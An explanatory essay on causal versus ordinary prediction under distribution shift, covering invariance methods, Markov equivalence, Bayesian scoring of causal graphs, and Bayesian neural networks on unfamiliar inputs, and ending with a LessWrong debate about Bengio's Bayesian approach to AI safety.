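The features may also have been wrongly labelled. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. Many of the features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relationship to the outcome changed most between domains. That relationship hardly changed for many features labelled non-causal. They conclude that either the labels are wrong or there are unrecorded common causes.

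Wrong labels alone would not rescue the causal predictor, though. Nastl and Hardt tried dropping each causal feature in turn, and also tested 500 random subsets of features for each task. Nothing clearly beat the full set except in a task about predicting whether students answer a question correctly. There, accuracy in new schools improved when the model did *not* know which skill the question tested, which is about as clear a cause as the study contains. (500 subsets is a tiny sample when a table has thousands of features, so this check is more convincing for the small tables.)

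Unrecorded causes are harder to dismiss as an explanation, and *When Shift Happens* (2025), the paper behind the conference talk, treats them as the main one. If a hidden variable affects both the features and the outcome, and its distribution differs between places, then the relationship between the recorded causes and the outcome will also change. Other features can then improve predictions by acting as proxies for the hidden variable.

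Suppose 90% of households in financial hardship receive food stamps and 10% of other households do, but the records don't show hardship. Hardship affects 20% of households in one state and 60% in another. A model trained in the first state with no relevant cause among its inputs can only predict "no food stamps" for everyone, which is right 74% of the time in the first state and 42% in the second. If the records also show whether a household's phone has been cut off, and this matches hardship 90% of the time in both states, then predicting food stamps only for households whose phones have been cut off is right 82% of the time in both.

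Having a phone cut off does not cause anyone to receive food stamps. An invariance method would tend to reject this feature, because the chance of receiving food stamps given a cut-off phone is 65% in the first state and 84% in the second. Yet including the feature would have kept accuracy stable. Nastl and Hardt's data are consistent with this example. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains, although the anti-causal features were almost useless on their own.

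The mechanism that produces the outcome may also differ from place to place, and no choice of features solves that problem. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California, a difference that would not surprise social scientists.

### How large a shift has to be

The shifts in these tables may also be too mild for causal knowledge to pay. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example where we can calculate the break-even point. A disease $Y$ has two causes and two symptoms:

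$$
\begin{aligned}
Y &= X_1 + X_2 + U_Y \\
X_3 &= Y + U_3 \\
X_4 &= Y + U_4
\end{aligned}
$$

All the noise terms have variance 1. In the new population, the mechanism for the symptom $X_3$ adds an extra amount $t$, while the one for $X_4$ stays the same. The average squared errors are:

| Features used | Error in the new population |
|---|---|
| Causes only | $1$ |
| Causes and the stable symptom | $1/2$ |
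| Everything | $1/3 + t^2/9$ |

The full model in effect averages three equally noisy estimates of $Y$, namely $X_1 + X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$, so a shift of $t$ in one of them moves the prediction by $t/3$. The full model's mean squared error is then $1/3 + t^2/9$, which equals the causal model's error of 1 when $t = \sqrt{6}$. A symptom therefore has to shift by about two and a half standard deviations of its noise before the causes alone predict better. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in their own simulations, where causal features did better only under strong shifts.

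Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the causal feature performed best after the relationship between the other features and the outcome reversed. But their equation computes the outcome from those other features, so they are causes too if the equation is read as a causal model. The simulation shows the value of avoiding features whose relationship with the outcome is about to reverse, whether or not they are causal.

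Strong shifts do occur in practice. Nastl and Hardt describe a model of pneumonia deaths trained on hospital records. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to decide who could safely stay at home, they would have removed the treatment that made its predictions true. None of the 16 tables contains a shift like this, caused by people acting on the prediction.

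The study is good evidence against using only the known causes as predictors, at least for ordinary tables and ordinary regional or demographic differences. It is much weaker evidence against full causal theories, which can use symptoms as well as causes and can relearn a mechanism that has changed. However, nobody in this debate has shown that a full causal theory outperforms a well-tuned ordinary model on these tables, so it seems fair to leave the burden of proof on proponents of causal methods, as Nastl and Hardt do.

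### Broad training data

Another way to make a model robust is to train it on situations so varied that few later ones differ much from the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues conceded part of this in 2019. In the dialogue that ends their paper, two students agree that ordinary training can find the stable relationships if a perfect predictor exists and the data come from enough environments.

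Colored MNIST shows how this could work even with noisy labels. Colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled training images. Suppose a share $q$ of the images came instead from environments where it matches only 10% of the time. Colour would then be right in $0.85(1-q) + 0.10\,q$ of all the images. Once $q$ passes about 13%, this falls below the 75% for shape, and the most accurate rule is to go by shape whenever the two conflict. Ordinary training would then favour this rule without a penalty or labels for each image's environment.

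The best-known evidence comes from image models. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, lost much less accuracy than earlier models on unusual versions of standard test images. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Alex Fang and colleagues varied the size of the training set, the variety of the images, the use of captions and the training objective, and found that the variety of the images explained nearly all of the gain. Variety in the training data probably also explains some of the AI weather model's success with record heat.

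Variety in the training data can't fully explain Nastl and Hardt's result, because half of their tasks had fewer than two usable training domains. If a kind of change has never happened anywhere in the data, variety also gives no particular reason to expect good predictions after it, whereas a correct causal theory does. In the calculation above, ordinary training needed many images with the colours reversed, while IRM needed none. The two explanations are not entirely opposed, though, since a network might become robust by learning causal structure from varied data without anyone building it in, as Richens and Everitt's theorem would suggest for an agent robust to enough shifts.

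### A few examples from the new place

In practice, a user often has a little data from the new conditions. Kostin and colleagues study how to use such data when it is unknown which features are stable. Their method trains one model for each plausible set of features on the plentiful old data, then uses a few labelled examples from the new population to discard the models that do badly there. If all of them do badly, it uses a model trained on the new examples alone.

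In simulations of the disease example, this procedure relied on all the features when the shift was small, and on the causes and the stable symptom when the shift was large. Eight labelled examples were enough for it to do this fairly well. It did noticeably worse on medium-sized shifts with only four, because four examples were too few to distinguish good models from bad ones.

Kostin and colleagues also proved that if two candidate models differ in error by $\Delta$, any such method needs on the order of $1/\Delta$ new examples to benefit reliably from having the better one on its list. In the disease example with $t = 3$, the full model's error exceeds that of the stable model by 0.83. With $t = 1.3$ the difference is only 0.02, so telling them apart takes roughly forty times as many examples, but choosing the worse model increases the error by only 0.02.

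## Several causal theories, one dataset: what a posterior adds

A Bayesian learner keeps several candidates, as Kostin and colleagues' method does, but it weights them instead of discarding any. It has to keep several causal theories because more than one can fit even unlimited observations.

### Chains, forks and colliders

In the first hospital, infection causes fever and fever determines the ward. Someone who had only the hospital's records could link fever to the other two variables in four ways:

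| | Graph | Infection and ward, all patients | Infection and ward, patients with fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | infection → fever → ward | related | unrelated |
| Reversed chain | ward → fever → infection | related | unrelated |
| Fork | infection ← fever → ward | related | unrelated |
| Collider | infection → fever ← ward | unrelated | related |

In the chain, infection affects the ward only through fever. Once we know a patient has a fever, learning about the infection doesn't help us guess the ward. The reversed chain and the fork have the same property, so these three graphs form a Markov equivalence class.

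The collider produces a pattern in the records that none of the other three graphs would. Suppose infections and an overheated east ward both cause fevers, and the hospital assigns wards at random. Infection and ward are then unrelated among patients as a whole, but a feverish patient in the cool west ward is probably infected, because something must have caused the fever.

Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, *Causal de Finetti*, 2022). Three variables allow 25 graphs, which fall into 11 equivalence classes. The six graphs in the largest class link all three variables to one another and so imply no independences.

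Inferring a graph from independences also requires assuming *faithfulness*, which means that any independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel out. This assumption would fail if a drug raised a risk by one route and lowered it equally by another, because the drug and the risk would look unrelated.

The members of a class can predict very different effects for the same intervention. Suppose a vaccine prevents every infection. If the chain is right, the share of patients in the east ward falls from 50% to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 23%. If the reversed chain or the fork is right, the share stays at 50%. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a general version of this example, with two opposite chains that produce identical observations.

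### The causal hierarchy

Bareinboim and colleagues follow Pearl in sorting questions into three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. The first two correspond to $P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(Y \mid do(X))$. Imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case if $X$ had been different. They prove that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions at the next layer open (the *causal hierarchy theorem*). "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

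For every causal model, there is another that predicts the same observations but a different result for some intervention. If the variables are related, we can build this second model by having a single hidden variable cause all of them, so that none affects any other.

A rival theory can even include a strong effect where the records show no correlation. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, retold here with invented details, half of all patients would recover without treatment, and half, independently, carry a certain gene. Treatment cures the carriers who would not otherwise recover. But doctors treat only the patients who have both traits or neither, so they never treat anyone it would help. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated. If the doctors treated everybody, 75% would recover.

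A randomised trial would reveal that effect, but trials have limits too. Suppose half of the patients in each arm survive. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. No trial can distinguish these two models, even though a treated patient who died would have died anyway under the first model and survived without treatment under the second.

Even unlimited observational data can leave out information about interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, for one family of models with $n$ variables, the missing information grows in proportion to $n^2$, or roughly a fixed amount for each pair of variables. This is a worst case, and much less may be missing for other families.

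### Assumptions that reveal the direction

Under the hierarchy theorem, a learner can infer causes from observations only by adding an assumption. Some assumptions are enough to recover the direction of a causal arrow.

One common assumption is that the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise. Let $X$ be the roll of a die, and let $Y$ be $X$ plus 0 or 1, depending on a coin toss. Whatever the roll, $Y$ has two equally likely values, so the noise has the same distribution for every $X$. If $X$ were instead the effect of $Y$, the noise would depend on $Y$, because $X$ may be 3 or 4 when $Y$ is 4, but must be 1 when $Y$ is 1 and 6 when $Y$ is 7. A learner that assumes independent noise therefore concludes that $X$ causes $Y$.

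Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues showed in 2006 that this approach works for linear equations if the noise is not Gaussian (doesn't follow a bell curve). With Gaussian noise, the backward equation fits as well as the forward one, so the fit doesn't show which variable is the cause. Later work extended the approach to nonlinear equations.

This conclusion depends entirely on the assumption. A process in which $Y$ causes $X$, with noise that disappears at the extremes, would produce exactly the same dice data. The learner would then infer the wrong direction, and more data would only increase the probability it assigns to that direction.

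### Two theories and ten experiments

In one case where the noise assumption doesn't help, a learner has many records of two variables, $X$ and $Y$, that each take the value 0 or 1. Each variable equals 1 in half of the records, and the two agree in 80% of them. In theory A, $X$ causes $Y$. $X$ is 1 with probability 0.5, and $Y$ then takes the same value as $X$ with probability 0.8. In theory B, $Y$ causes $X$ in the same way. Each theory has a prior probability of 0.5.

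The record $X = 1, Y = 1$ has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 under both theories, and each of the other three combinations also has the same probability under both. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for any number of records, so each theory keeps its probability of 0.5.

What will happen if somebody sets $X$ to 1? Under theory A, $Y$ will be 1 with probability 0.8. Under theory B, setting $X$ has no effect on $Y$, so the probability stays at 0.5. The posterior predictive is

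$$P(Y = 1 \mid do(X = 1)) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

Now an experimenter sets $X$ to 1 ten times and finds $Y = 1$ eight times. The likelihood ratio of theory A to theory B is

$$\frac{0.8^8 \times 0.2^2}{0.5^{10}} = \frac{0.00671}{0.00098} \approx 6.9$$

With equal priors, the ten experiments raise the probability of theory A to 6.9/7.9, or about 0.87, and lower that of theory B to 0.13. A million more observations could not have shifted these probabilities. The new prediction is 0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.76.

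A learner that settled on theory B at the start, as ordinary training might, would predict 50%, and further training within theory B would mislead it. Heckerman worked out that under theory A, the results of such an experiment are evidence about how $Y$ responds to $X$, but under theory B they are only evidence about how common $Y = 1$ is in general. If the learner's estimate rested on just 20 earlier records, the experiment would move it from 10/20 to 18/30, and the learner would predict 60% whether the experimenter set $X$ to 1 or to 0. The learner that kept both theories would predict 76% and 24%, respectively.

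A learner that settled on theory A would have predicted 80% from the start, without any experiments. Keeping both theories protects against picking the wrong one, but until the experiments are done, it gives a less accurate prediction than picking the right one. The averaged prediction of 65% is then 15 points from the truth whichever theory is correct. A learner that picks a theory at random is exactly right half the time and off by 30 points the other half. The average squared error is 0.0225 for the learner that averages and 0.045 for the one that picks.

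The posterior also separates two reasons for being unsure. Even if we knew theory A was true, $Y$ would differ from $X$ in 20% of cases, and experiments could not change that. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) calls this *aleatoric* uncertainty. Not knowing whether theory A or theory B is true is *epistemic* uncertainty, which experiments can reduce. In the example, epistemic uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation of the two theories' predictions weighted by the posterior, falls from 15 percentage points to 10.

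These results depend on which theories are considered. If we add theory C, in which a hidden variable drives both $X$ and $Y$ and neither affects the other, and give all three theories a prior probability of one third, the same ten experiments leave theory A with 77% and theories B and C with 11% each. More experiments that set $X$ can't separate B from C, because $X$ doesn't affect $Y$ in either theory. Separating them requires setting $Y$. Heckerman gives an example of how little observations may reveal about hidden causes. One theory is that a hidden gene predisposes people to both heart disease and lung disease. The other adds that heart disease also causes lung disease. Both start at 50%, and observing two patients with both diseases raises the second to just 51%.

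### Scoring a graph

Theories A and B came with exact probabilities. A graph usually comes without them, so the learner has to estimate them from the same data that it uses to judge the graph. The Bayesian score for a graph $G$ is its *marginal likelihood*:

$$P(D \mid G) = \int P(D \mid \theta, G)\, P(\theta \mid G)\, d\theta$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the unknown probabilities in the graph. The integral averages the fit over every possible setting of $\theta$, weighted by the prior, whereas ordinary fitting uses only the best setting. You can get the same number by predicting each record from the earlier ones and multiplying together the probabilities given to the actual records.

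For a yes-or-no variable that is 1 in $k$ of $n$ records, with every value of its unknown probability equally likely beforehand, the integral is

$$\int_0^1 p^k (1 - p)^{n - k}\, dp = \frac{k!\,(n - k)!}{(n + 1)!}$$

Suppose we have twenty records, ten with $X = 0$ and ten with $X = 1$, and $Y = 1$ in half of them overall. We compare the graph $X \to Y$ with a graph that has no arrow. The graph with the arrow has a separate probability that $Y = 1$ for each value of $X$, while the other has just one. The term for $X$ is the same in both graphs, so it cancels from the comparison.

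| Cases of $Y = 1$ when $X = 0$ | Cases of $Y = 1$ when $X = 1$ | Best fit, arrow ÷ no arrow | Marginal likelihood, arrow ÷ no arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 47 | 16 |

Adding an arrow can never worsen the best fit, because setting the arrow graph's two probabilities equal gives the simpler graph. The marginal likelihood penalises the extra arrow because it averages over all pairs of probabilities, and most pairs fit the data badly. With counts of 4 and 6, the arrow improves the best fit too little to offset this penalty, so the simpler graph wins, but with counts of 2 and 8 the improvement is easily large enough.

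*Causal Discovery from a Mixture of Experimental and Observational Data* (Cooper and Yoo, 2013; first published in the 1990s) extends this score to data that include interventions. If the experimenter set a variable's value in a record, that value reveals nothing about the variable's own mechanism, so the score leaves it out when evaluating that mechanism but still counts it as a cause of other variables. In the paper's example of 11 records, the experimenter set $X_1$ twice and $X_2$ four times, which leaves nine records about the mechanism of $X_1$ and seven about that of $X_2$.

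Bayes' rule turns these scores into posteriors. The probability that $X$ directly causes $Y$ is the total posterior of all the graphs with an arrow from $X$ to $Y$. With more than a handful of variables, there are too many graphs to add up, so a learner has to approximate this total.

### Priors over theories

Even a prior that looks neutral can favour one direction. Suppose there are ten records, four with $X = 1$ and $Y = 1$, four with $X = 1$ and $Y = 0$, and two with $X = 0$ and $Y = 0$. With the flat prior from the last calculation, $X \to Y$ scores 30% higher than $Y \to X$, although these graphs are Markov equivalent and the records contain no evidence about direction.

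The cause is an inconsistency in the prior. A flat prior on a probability works like having already seen one imaginary record of each outcome. For $X \to Y$, the flat priors on $Y$ given $X$ amount to one imaginary record for each of the four combinations of $X$ and $Y$. That makes two records for each value of $X$, but the flat prior on $X$ amounts to only one. *Learning Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering, 2013, also originally from the 1990s) solves this by deriving every graph's prior from a single imaginary dataset. The two directions then tie exactly. The change also lowers the 16 in the table to 11, so the choice between an arrow and no arrow also depends somewhat on the prior.

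A tie between equivalent causal graphs is an optional assumption. Heckerman considers it reasonable when we know little about a subject. It is less reasonable for a doctor who doesn't know which of two diseases causes the other but has a definite idea of how each could do so. For example, if the doctor expects a strong effect in one direction and a weak one in the other, the strength of the correlation is evidence about which disease is the cause.

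The graphs themselves also need priors. Heckerman and colleagues ask an expert to draw a graph, then multiply a candidate's prior by a constant $\kappa$ below 1 for every arrow by which it differs from the drawing:

$$P(G) \propto \kappa^{\text{number of differing arrows}}$$

The method was tested on simulated data from Alarm, a network of 36 variables about ventilators in intensive care. The "expert" graph was a deliberately corrupted copy of the true network. From 100 records, the method learned a distribution whose distance from the truth, measured by cross-entropy (zero for a perfect match), was 1.6, compared with 13.6 for a network with no arrows. This result used $\kappa$ = 1/17, and trusting the corrupted graph either more or less gave worse results. However, the test measured how well the learned network matched the pattern of the data, and a network can do that perfectly with some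 of its arrows reversed.

If the expert's drawing is empty, the same formula becomes a *sparsity* prior, which penalises every arrow. This prior cannot determine the direction of an arrow within a Markov equivalence class, because all graphs in a class have the same number of arrows.

Bengio proposes a prior based on description length, in which a theory that takes $L$ bits to write down has a probability proportional to $2^{-L}$. Each extra bit halves that probability. This prior can favour one member of a class if one direction of causation is shorter to describe. Bengio expects it to favour established human theories too, since a learner can specify one by citing the paper or encyclopedia entry that contains it. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. If theory A took ten bits more than theory B, it would start about a thousand times less probable, and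 observations would never change that ratio. Experiments would, but at the rate in the example above, it would take 36 of them to make the two theories equally probable.

Knowledge of the subject can be more useful in a prior than any general preference for simplicity. Lange and Kording mention that people use the order of events as a cue to their causes. If patients always caught the infection before they reached a ward, the ward did not cause it, and the learner can assign a prior of zero to every graph with an arrow from ward to infection. The order of events should be certain before this is done, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

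### What many hospitals reveal

Data from several environments can also distinguish between equivalent graphs. Guo and colleagues explain why, using a causal version of a theorem Bruno de Finetti published in 1931.

De Finetti's theorem concerns *exchangeable* data, meaning data whose probability doesn't depend on their order. Patients at a hospital with an unknown infection rate are an example. To the learner they are not independent, since an infected patient suggests a higher rate and so makes the next infection more likely. De Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no results behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden rate $\theta$ at random, then drawn every result independently at that rate. This is a classic justification for Bayesian statistics, because treating the order as irrelevant commits us to a prior over an unknown rate.

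Guo and colleagues consider pairs $(X_n, Y_n)$, such as the infection and fever of patient $n$. They add one condition: once we know whether the first $n$ patients had the infection, learning about another patient's infection doesn't help us guess who among the first $n$ had a fever. It follows that there are two hidden quantities, $\theta$ for the mechanism of $X$ and $\psi$ for the mechanism that produces $Y$ from $X$, and that they are statistically independent:

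$$P(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_N, y_N) = \iint \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(y_n \mid x_n, \psi)\, P(x_n \mid \theta)\, d\mu(\theta)\, d\nu(\psi)$$

The principle of independent causal mechanisms, which is usually an informal idea, thereby becomes a condition that a learner can test.

The test can separate theories A and B without any experiments. Suppose there are many hospitals, with an infection rate of 20% in half of them and 80% in the rest. Independently of that, infection and fever agree 70% of the time in half of the hospitals and 90% in the rest. If we pool all the patients, infection and fever are each present half the time and agree in 80% of cases, exactly as in the two-theory example, so we cannot tell the causal direction from the pooled data.

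Suppose we now draw two patients from each hospital. If the first is infected, that patient has an 80% chance of having a fever, whether or not the second is infected. The second patient's infection status is evidence about the hospital's infection rate, but that rate doesn't affect the first patient's chance of fever once we know that the first patient is infected.

We can also run the same test backwards. Given that the first patient has a fever, the chance that that patient is infected is 86% if the second patient also has a fever and 72% if not. The second patient's fever is evidence about how common infection is at the hospital, which matters when we are guessing the cause of the first patient's fever. Only the forward test shows the independence, so infection causes fever.

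Guo and colleagues prove that such tests identify the exact causal graph, not just its Markov equivalence class, if there are enough environments and every mechanism varies between them. If all hospitals had the same rates, the second patient would never be informative, and the tests could not distinguish the two causal directions. Differences between hospitals therefore make it easier to discover the direction of an effect, although they make it harder to transfer a known effect from one hospital to another.

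The theorem helps to justify the multi-environment methods that did poorly on real tables, but it assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the mechanisms vary independently. Those tables may not meet these conditions. Poorer hospitals might have both higher infection rates and less effective treatment for fever, in which case neither the forward test nor the backward one would find independent variation. Guo and colleagues' two-variable procedure would still return an answer, because it picks whichever causal pattern fits best.

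Another obstacle is the number of environments the procedure needs. In simulations that met all the conditions, its accuracy on two variables approached 100% as the number of environments rose towards 4,000. Guo and colleagues used 10,000 environments for graphs of three variables and 100,000 for graphs of four. They drew only two samples from each environment and suggest that a better algorithm could use fewer environments by taking more samples from each.

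## Does averaging over hypotheses make a learner cautious on unfamiliar inputs?

Bengio lists confidently wrong predictions about harm among the things we can't tolerate from a superintelligent AI. A posterior is supposed to help because hypotheses that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones, and the learner would be careful where they disagree.

The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse mentions a network that was meant to distinguish types of tank but learned to distinguish night from day. Suppose that in every training photograph, type A tanks appear by day and type B tanks by night. One hypothesis classifies the tank by its shape and another by the picture's brightness. Both give the right answer a probability of 95% on every training photograph, so the data can't distinguish them, and each has a posterior of 50%. When the learner then sees a type A tank at night, the shape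 hypothesis gives type A a probability of 95% and the brightness hypothesis gives it 5%, so the average is 50%. A network that had learned only the brightness hypothesis would be 95% sure of the wrong answer.

### Measuring disagreement

A prediction of 50% can also describe a coin toss, where the uncertainty is aleatoric and more data wouldn't help. The uncertainty about the tank is mostly epistemic, since a single labelled photograph of a type A tank at night would raise the probability of the shape hypothesis from 50% to 95%.

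For a yes-or-no outcome, the two kinds add up exactly. Let $p_H$ be the probability that hypothesis $H$ gives to "yes", and $\bar{p}$ the posterior average:

$$\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p}) = \sum_H P(H \mid D)\, p_H (1 - p_H) + \sum_H P(H \mid D)\, (p_H - \bar{p})^2$$

The left side is the variance of the outcome, which measures the learner's total uncertainty. The first sum is the average noise that the hypotheses imply, and the second is their disagreement. For the tank at night, the equation is 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025, so most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. For a type A tank by day, both hypotheses give a probability of 95%, so the total is 0.0475 and none of it comes from disagreement.

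Disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty because new data change the prediction only by changing the weights of the hypotheses. If the hypotheses all predict the same thing, changing their weights doesn't change the average. If they differ, evidence that puts all the weight on one of them reduces the second sum to zero. But the sum depends only on the hypotheses the learner has and the weights it gives them, so it can be large when the learner's prediction is good, or close to zero when the prediction is badly wrong.

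### Weights the data never touched

A *Bayesian neural network* treats every possible setting of a network's weights as a hypothesis. Nobody can calculate the posterior over so many weights exactly, so most researchers use approximations that need relatively little computation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs far more, but it samples networks nearly in proportion to their posterior probability. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used it on a 20-layer image classifier, and the near-exact posterior performed surprisingly badly on altered images.

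*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain why a Bayesian neural network can do worse than a single conventionally trained network on unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the Bayesian network was over 5% more accurate than the single network. On the most heavily pixelated versions of those images, it got 44% right, while the single network got 69%.

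Smaller networks that read handwritten digits failed in similar ways. When the images had fog added or their brightness changed, one version of the Bayesian network did no better than random guessing. An *ensemble* of ten networks, trained separately and then averaged, stayed above 90% accuracy. The Bayesian networks held up fairly well, though, when the digits were only rotated or moved.

The corners of the images are black in every handwritten digit in the training set. Black pixels have the value zero, so the network multiplies their weights by zero, and every value of those weights fits the data equally well. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the prior over those weights unchanged, and each network drawn from the posterior has random weights on its corner pixels. These weights have no effect until somebody adds noise to the corners, and then they feed random numbers into the rest of the network.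 Conventional training includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes any weight that doesn't improve the fit towards zero, so the single network ends up ignoring the corners.

A network with one unknown weight is enough to show the effect. Let the prediction be

$$y = \max(0,\; x_1 + w\, x_2)$$

where $x_2$ was zero in all the training data and the prior on $w$ is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new input has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Conventional training sets $w = 0$ and predicts 1. The Bayesian average is 1.76, because the maximum cuts off the negative results and keeps the large positive ones. In a purely linear model, the random weights would cancel out and the average would still be 1.

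The same thing happens with any combination of inputs that stayed constant in training, such as the difference between two pixels that always matched. Izmailov and colleagues checked this by adding noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The Bayesian neural network's accuracy fell sharply, while the single network's barely changed. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions that varied most.

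The single network had no evidence that the corners were irrelevant, though. Its penalty on large weights amounts to assuming that an input that never varied in training doesn't matter. This assumption suits corrupted photographs, because fog doesn't change the correct label. If a mark in the corner meant "read this digit upside down", the single network would ignore it and remain confident, while the Bayesian hypotheses would rightly give different predictions. In the one-weight example, their predictions have a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with zero on the training data. A user who looked at this spread as well as the average would have had a warning, which accuracy figures don't measure.

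Izmailov and colleagues' repair is a different prior for the first layer of weights:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\Sigma$ measures how much the training inputs varied in each direction, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Weights for directions that never varied now start close to zero and stay there. This prior made the Bayesian networks more accurate in both main tests, and roughly level with ensembles. However, the Bayesian average still did worse than a single network on photographs with altered contrast, and one type of digit-reading network needed a further change to its prior.

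The repair also makes the spread of predictions less useful as a warning. If the prior standard deviation of $w$ in the example drops from 1 to 0.1, the average prediction returns to 1.00, but the spread shrinks from 2.1 to 0.3. The new prior builds in the conventional network's assumption that constant inputs don't matter, which removes most of the uncertainty along with most of the error.

Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that neural networks with only some Bayesian layers can outperform fully Bayesian ones, as Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie recount in *Robust Domain Generalisation with Causal Invariant Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024). Roy and colleagues found in 2024 that Bayesian neural networks fit their data better if they give similar posterior weight to different parameter settings that compute the same function.

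### When every hypothesis is false

In those experiments, the hypotheses included a good one, the single network's weights, but the posterior stayed too spread out. Under *misspecification*, where none of the hypotheses is true, the posterior may instead settle on a false one with near certainty.

Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 60% of the time, and gives each a prior of 50%. The coin is in fact fair. Each toss changes the log odds in favour of 60%, on average, by

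$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 0.067$$

This is a tiny amount, but it adds up to 66.8 over 1,000 tosses, which is odds of about $10^{29}$ to 1. If exactly half the tosses are heads, the learner's beliefs develop like this:

| Tosses | Odds for 60% over 30% | Predicted chance of heads | Disagreement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 45% | 15 points |
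| 10 | 2 to 1 | 50% | 14 points |
| 100 | 790 to 1 | 60% | 1 point |
| 1,000 | $10^{29}$ to 1 | 60% | practically zero |

After ten tosses, the prediction is almost exactly right because the two errors cancel. More data then make it worse. By the end, the prediction is off by ten points, even though the learner's measured epistemic uncertainty is essentially zero.

The learner could easily find out that something is wrong. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time should give about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 15, so 500 heads is more than six standard deviations too low. Bayes' rule doesn't include this check, because it only compares hypotheses with one another. Adding a third hypothesis of 50%, with the same prior as the others, would fix the problem. After 1,000 tosses, the learner would favor it over the 60% hypothesis by about 700 million to 1.

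Causal theories can fail in the same way. In the earlier example with two variables, theory A was that $X$ causes $Y$, theory B was that $Y$ causes $X$, and theory C was that a hidden variable drives both. Suppose C is true but the learner considers only A and B. An experimenter sets $X$ to 1 a hundred times, and $Y$ is 1 in fifty of them. Theory B predicted fifty and theory A predicted eighty, so the odds in favour of B reach about five billion to one. The learner is now practically certain that setting $Y$ to 1 will make $X$ equal 1 in 80% of cases. The true figure is 50%, so a correctly run experiment has made the learner confident in a false prediction.

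A long list of hypotheses reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. This is why *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* by Bengio, Cohen and Malkin has to assume a sufficiently broad prior when it derives limits on the probability of harm.

### A posterior or an ensemble?

Ensembles can keep several hypotheses with much less computation than a posterior, and researchers often use them instead, as *Looking at the posterior* (2022) does. People on the forum LessWrong argued about whether a proper posterior is worth the trouble after *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, proposed building AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. The discussion soon turned to Bengio's own research plan.

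In the comments on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic whom other commenters call Ryan wrote that the Bayesian part of Bengio's plan "doesn't add much value". Skalse replied that handling unfamiliar situations is a core advantage of Bayesian methods, since ordinary training keeps only one hypothesis at a time. Ryan asked whether a neural network doesn't already combine a vast number of models. Skalse agreed that it probably does, to some extent, but said that networks still make confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, as in the tank example.

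Ryan then asked whether an ensemble of five networks helps and, if it doesn't, why five samples from a posterior would. Ryan also asked how a learner that needs a million samples, and has to be cautious about all of them, would ever do anything. Skalse thought that small ensembles don't help much in practice, and answered the question about a million samples with an analogy. We might give any particular floor plan for a random building less than a one-in-a-million chance and still be nearly certain that the building has a door.

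Ryan mainly argued that with a prior over ordinary neural networks, many networks in the posterior will rely on the same misleading clue that a single trained network would have picked up. Ryan added that anyone with a better prior could train an ordinary network to respect it. Skalse conceded that with a neural-network prior, a Bayesian learner should in the limit behave much like a large ensemble. Skalse had been very sceptical of Bayesian methods until talking to Bengio, and defended them as worth exploring without claiming that they solve the problem. A Bayesian learner might still approximate the posterior with fewer resources, have better theoretical guarantees, handle very improbable events more easily, or use a prior people can understand and change. Ryan thought only the last of these was useful, and that it didn't require Bayesian methods.

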